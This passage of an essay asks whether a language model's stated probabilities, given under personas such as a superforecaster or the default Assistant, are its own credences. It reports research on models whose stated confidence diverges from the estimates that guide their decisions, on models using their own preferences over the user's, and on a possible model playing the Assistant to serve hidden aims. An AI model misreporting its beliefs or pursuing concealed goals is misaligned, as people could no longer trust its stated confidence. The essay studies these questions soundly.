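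It is also unclear which roles to include. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues built a deliberately biased assistant that gave very different figures, so if it counts, almost nothing stays constant across roles. It was instructed to avoid sensible estimates, which is a good reason to leave it out. But excluding it for that reason assumes we can already tell sincere answers from insincere ones, which is what looking for constant estimates across roles was meant to let us do.

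### Choosing the persona that scores best

Hardly anyone would treat the biased assistant's numbers as the model's own credences, and the better reason for this is that the model produced them to fit a role. Inaccuracy can't be the reason, since people often hold inaccurate beliefs. But the model also produced the superforecaster's numbers to fit a role, so the same objection applies to them.

Trying many personas and keeping the one with the lowest Brier score selects for accuracy, but the most accurate persona's probabilities may not be the model's own credences. Similarly, a student who is convinced by a fringe theory of the economy may forecast better by saying what the standard textbook would predict than by giving their own opinion.

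A defender of the persona can reply that the two roles differ because one tells the model to depart from its best estimate, while the other tells it to give that estimate carefully. If a doctor revises a quick guess of 60% after someone says "take your time, you're good at this", the revised figure is still the doctor's belief, and probably the one to quote. A superforecaster persona may work the same way, as encouragement to be careful.

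This reply is somewhat convincing, especially for prompts that lead the model to consider evidence it had neglected. It is much weaker when the persona only makes the numbers more extreme, as the short one may have done. It also gives no way to choose between two careful personas that disagree, for example if a "cautious actuary" reliably gave 62% and a "decisive superforecaster" reliably gave 69%.

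### The default assistant's answer

Treating the answer given without an added persona as the model's own credence is at least a definite choice. Marks and colleagues argue that the Assistant is the character training has shaped most, and that training also shapes its beliefs. They consider it risky to attribute beliefs to the underlying model but sensible to attribute them to a character, as readers do with people in a novel. When someone asks a chatbot what it thinks, "it" most naturally refers to the Assistant.

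Even when two control prompts address the same Assistant, a small change in wording, such as asking "how likely is it?" instead of asking for "a probabilistic estimate", can change the answer. Training may also have taught the Assistant to state confidence in a way that people like. Its stated probability would then differ from whatever estimate it uses elsewhere, and there would be no special reason to treat the default answer as the model's own credence.

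Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the Assistant fully explains the model's behavior. The possibilities range from a model that only runs the character, as an operating system runs a program, to one that has its own aims and plays the character to serve them. Anthropic, where they work, says it is confident that personas are an important part of how assistants behave but less confident that they are a complete explanation. If something outside the Assistant also affects the answers, the Assistant's credence and the model's could differ.

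### The estimate that guides action

Economists often infer what people believe from what they do. By this standard, if a model outputs 67% but consistently acts as if the chance were 50%, the 67% is not its own credence.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical diagnosis. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, what it would do about the same patient. If the stated probability includes all the relevant information the model uses, its decisions shouldn't help predict who is ill among patients given the same probability. The decisions did help, so the models were using information that their probabilities left out, though for the strongest models the decisions added little. The researchers also checked whether a higher stated probability made the model more likely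 to choose actions that are useful when the patient is ill.

These tests assume nothing about how the model values different outcomes, so they apply widely, but they can't determine how extreme a credence is. If a persona turned every 63.4% into 67.1% and every 36.6% into 32.9%, the same patients would still share a probability and the order from least to most likely wouldn't change, so given the same decisions, the two sets of numbers would both pass or both fail.

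Researchers can fix the scale only by having the model make decisions with known stakes. Smolin and Wilder (2026) included such decisions in a larger test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case, some to get a probability and others to get a decision, such as whether to act if the chance was above a third, or whether to take a bet at the equivalent odds.

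They then estimated a single hidden number for each case and checked how well it predicted held-out answers. For the most capable models, it ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The relationship also held for kinds of decision and subject areas left out of the fitting. Weaker models did much worse. Stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of the hidden number, especially in the strong models.

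This is the best evidence here that a model's stated probability can reflect an underlying credence. It doesn't settle which persona's number to use, because the 16 prompts vary the required output, not the persona. In their main analysis, Smolin and Wilder also scale the hidden number to match the stated probabilities, so it isn't an independent check on whether those probabilities are too extreme.

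*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), however, reports that models often state well-calibrated confidence but mostly fail to use it when deciding whether to answer or abstain, even when the prompt sets a penalty for mistakes. The two findings can both be right, because a model's decisions could follow its estimate predictably and still make poor use of it by switching between answering and abstaining at the wrong level of confidence.

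Models may also be unable to identify what drives their choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety and two other qualities. A simple regression fitted to earlier choices predicted new ones 80% of the time. But the quality a model named as most important matched the regression's main driver only 61% of the time. Likewise, when a persona explains its forecast with a base rate and two adjustments, those may not be what produced the number.

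Bets could test whether a persona changes the model's own credence. An experimenter could offer the model a ticket that costs 65 cents and pays $1 if the event happens. The ticket is worth 2.1 cents more than it costs at the 67.1% the model gives under the superforecaster persona, and 1.6 cents less at the 63.4% it gives with the plain prompt. If the model buys under the persona and declines with the plain prompt, the persona has changed the estimate that guides its action. If it declines both times, the persona has probably changed only the number it states.

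A refusal could also reflect risk aversion, which researchers would have to estimate separately, as *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) does for models deciding whether to accept contracts. The model's choices would also have to depend on the stated payoffs. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites another study by Yamin and colleagues, in which models tended to use their own preferences instead of those the user had specified.

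If the bets did change with the persona, it would still be unclear whose credence had changed. Smolin and Wilder distinguish three possible holders of a belief: the base model, a single conversation and a persona. They let a model reason, then split the conversation into branches and measured how similar the estimates were within each branch. The estimates changed meaningfully as the model reasoned, so Smolin and Wilder conclude that attributing beliefs to a single conversation is sometimes useful. A plain conversation and a superforecaster conversation might then each have a credence, and neither would be more "the model's own" than the other.

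### No credence at all

Some of the writers who developed the simulated-author view would reject the search for the model's own credence. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator has no beliefs, though its characters appear to, and that a base model has no true voice behind its roles. Andreas likewise sees no reason to expect a model trained on conflicting authors to have an overall belief about any particular claim. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, rather than as one coherent view.

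An average over such a mixture, like the 59% in the two-author example, is a poor candidate for a credence because it combines uncertainty about the event with uncertainty about who is writing. Marks and colleagues speak of a model's credence that the Assistant lives in the 19th century, but that is a probability about the character. A model could be certain which forecaster it was imitating even if that forecaster was very unsure about the election.

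Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who attribute confidence to models usually mean it literally, as a mental state that helps to cause what the model does. They conclude that such states may exist but that the evidence is inconclusive. For example, a probe that predicts whether statements are true shows that the model contains relevant information, but does not show that this information takes the form of a degree of belief.

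Keeling and Street also doubt that the usual methods would measure models' credences if they had any. A stated probability is sampled at random, so any single answer may not match the model's credence. Repeating the question helps, but the spread of answers depends on the temperature. With two possible answers, a temperature of T raises the odds at a temperature of 1 to the power 1/T. A model that answers "yes" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 will do so about 84% of the time at 0.5 and 60% of the time at 2. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, is the least arbitrary choice. Even then, they see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should equal a degree of belief.

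Token probabilities have a different problem because they apply to words, whereas credences apply to claims. The probability of "Yes" leaves out other affirmative answers, such as "sure" and "absolutely". Even after adding those, some probability remains on irrelevant words. Dividing by the total for "yes" and "no" answers removes those words but also ignores replies such as "probably". Nobody has a clear rule for combining a 70% chance of writing "Yes" with a 12% chance of writing "probably". The numbers also change when the question is rephrased, so any rule that relies on one phrasing needs a reason for choosing it, as does any rule that relies on one persona.

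The work on decisions answers part of this scepticism. Keeling and Street point out that someone who defines credences by behaviour would look for consistent choices, and Smolin and Wilder have since found them in capable models. On that definition, some models plausibly have something close to credences, at least for the kinds of problem tested. Consistent choices don't show that the right kind of internal state causes them, so they don't establish that models have credences in the stricter, mental sense. Andreas and Shanahan and colleagues were also writing mainly about models without extensive assistant training, and that training may produce a more unified point of view than a collection of web pages would.

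Keeling and Street note that whether a calibrated probability reflects a belief doesn't matter if people only want useful numbers, because it is useful either way. It does matter for honesty. They quote a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that "a model could be calibrated by simply imitating a calibrated individual". If the model has one credence and a persona leaves it unchanged, at least one of the answers 63.4% and 67.1% is a misreport, and it could have the better Brier score.
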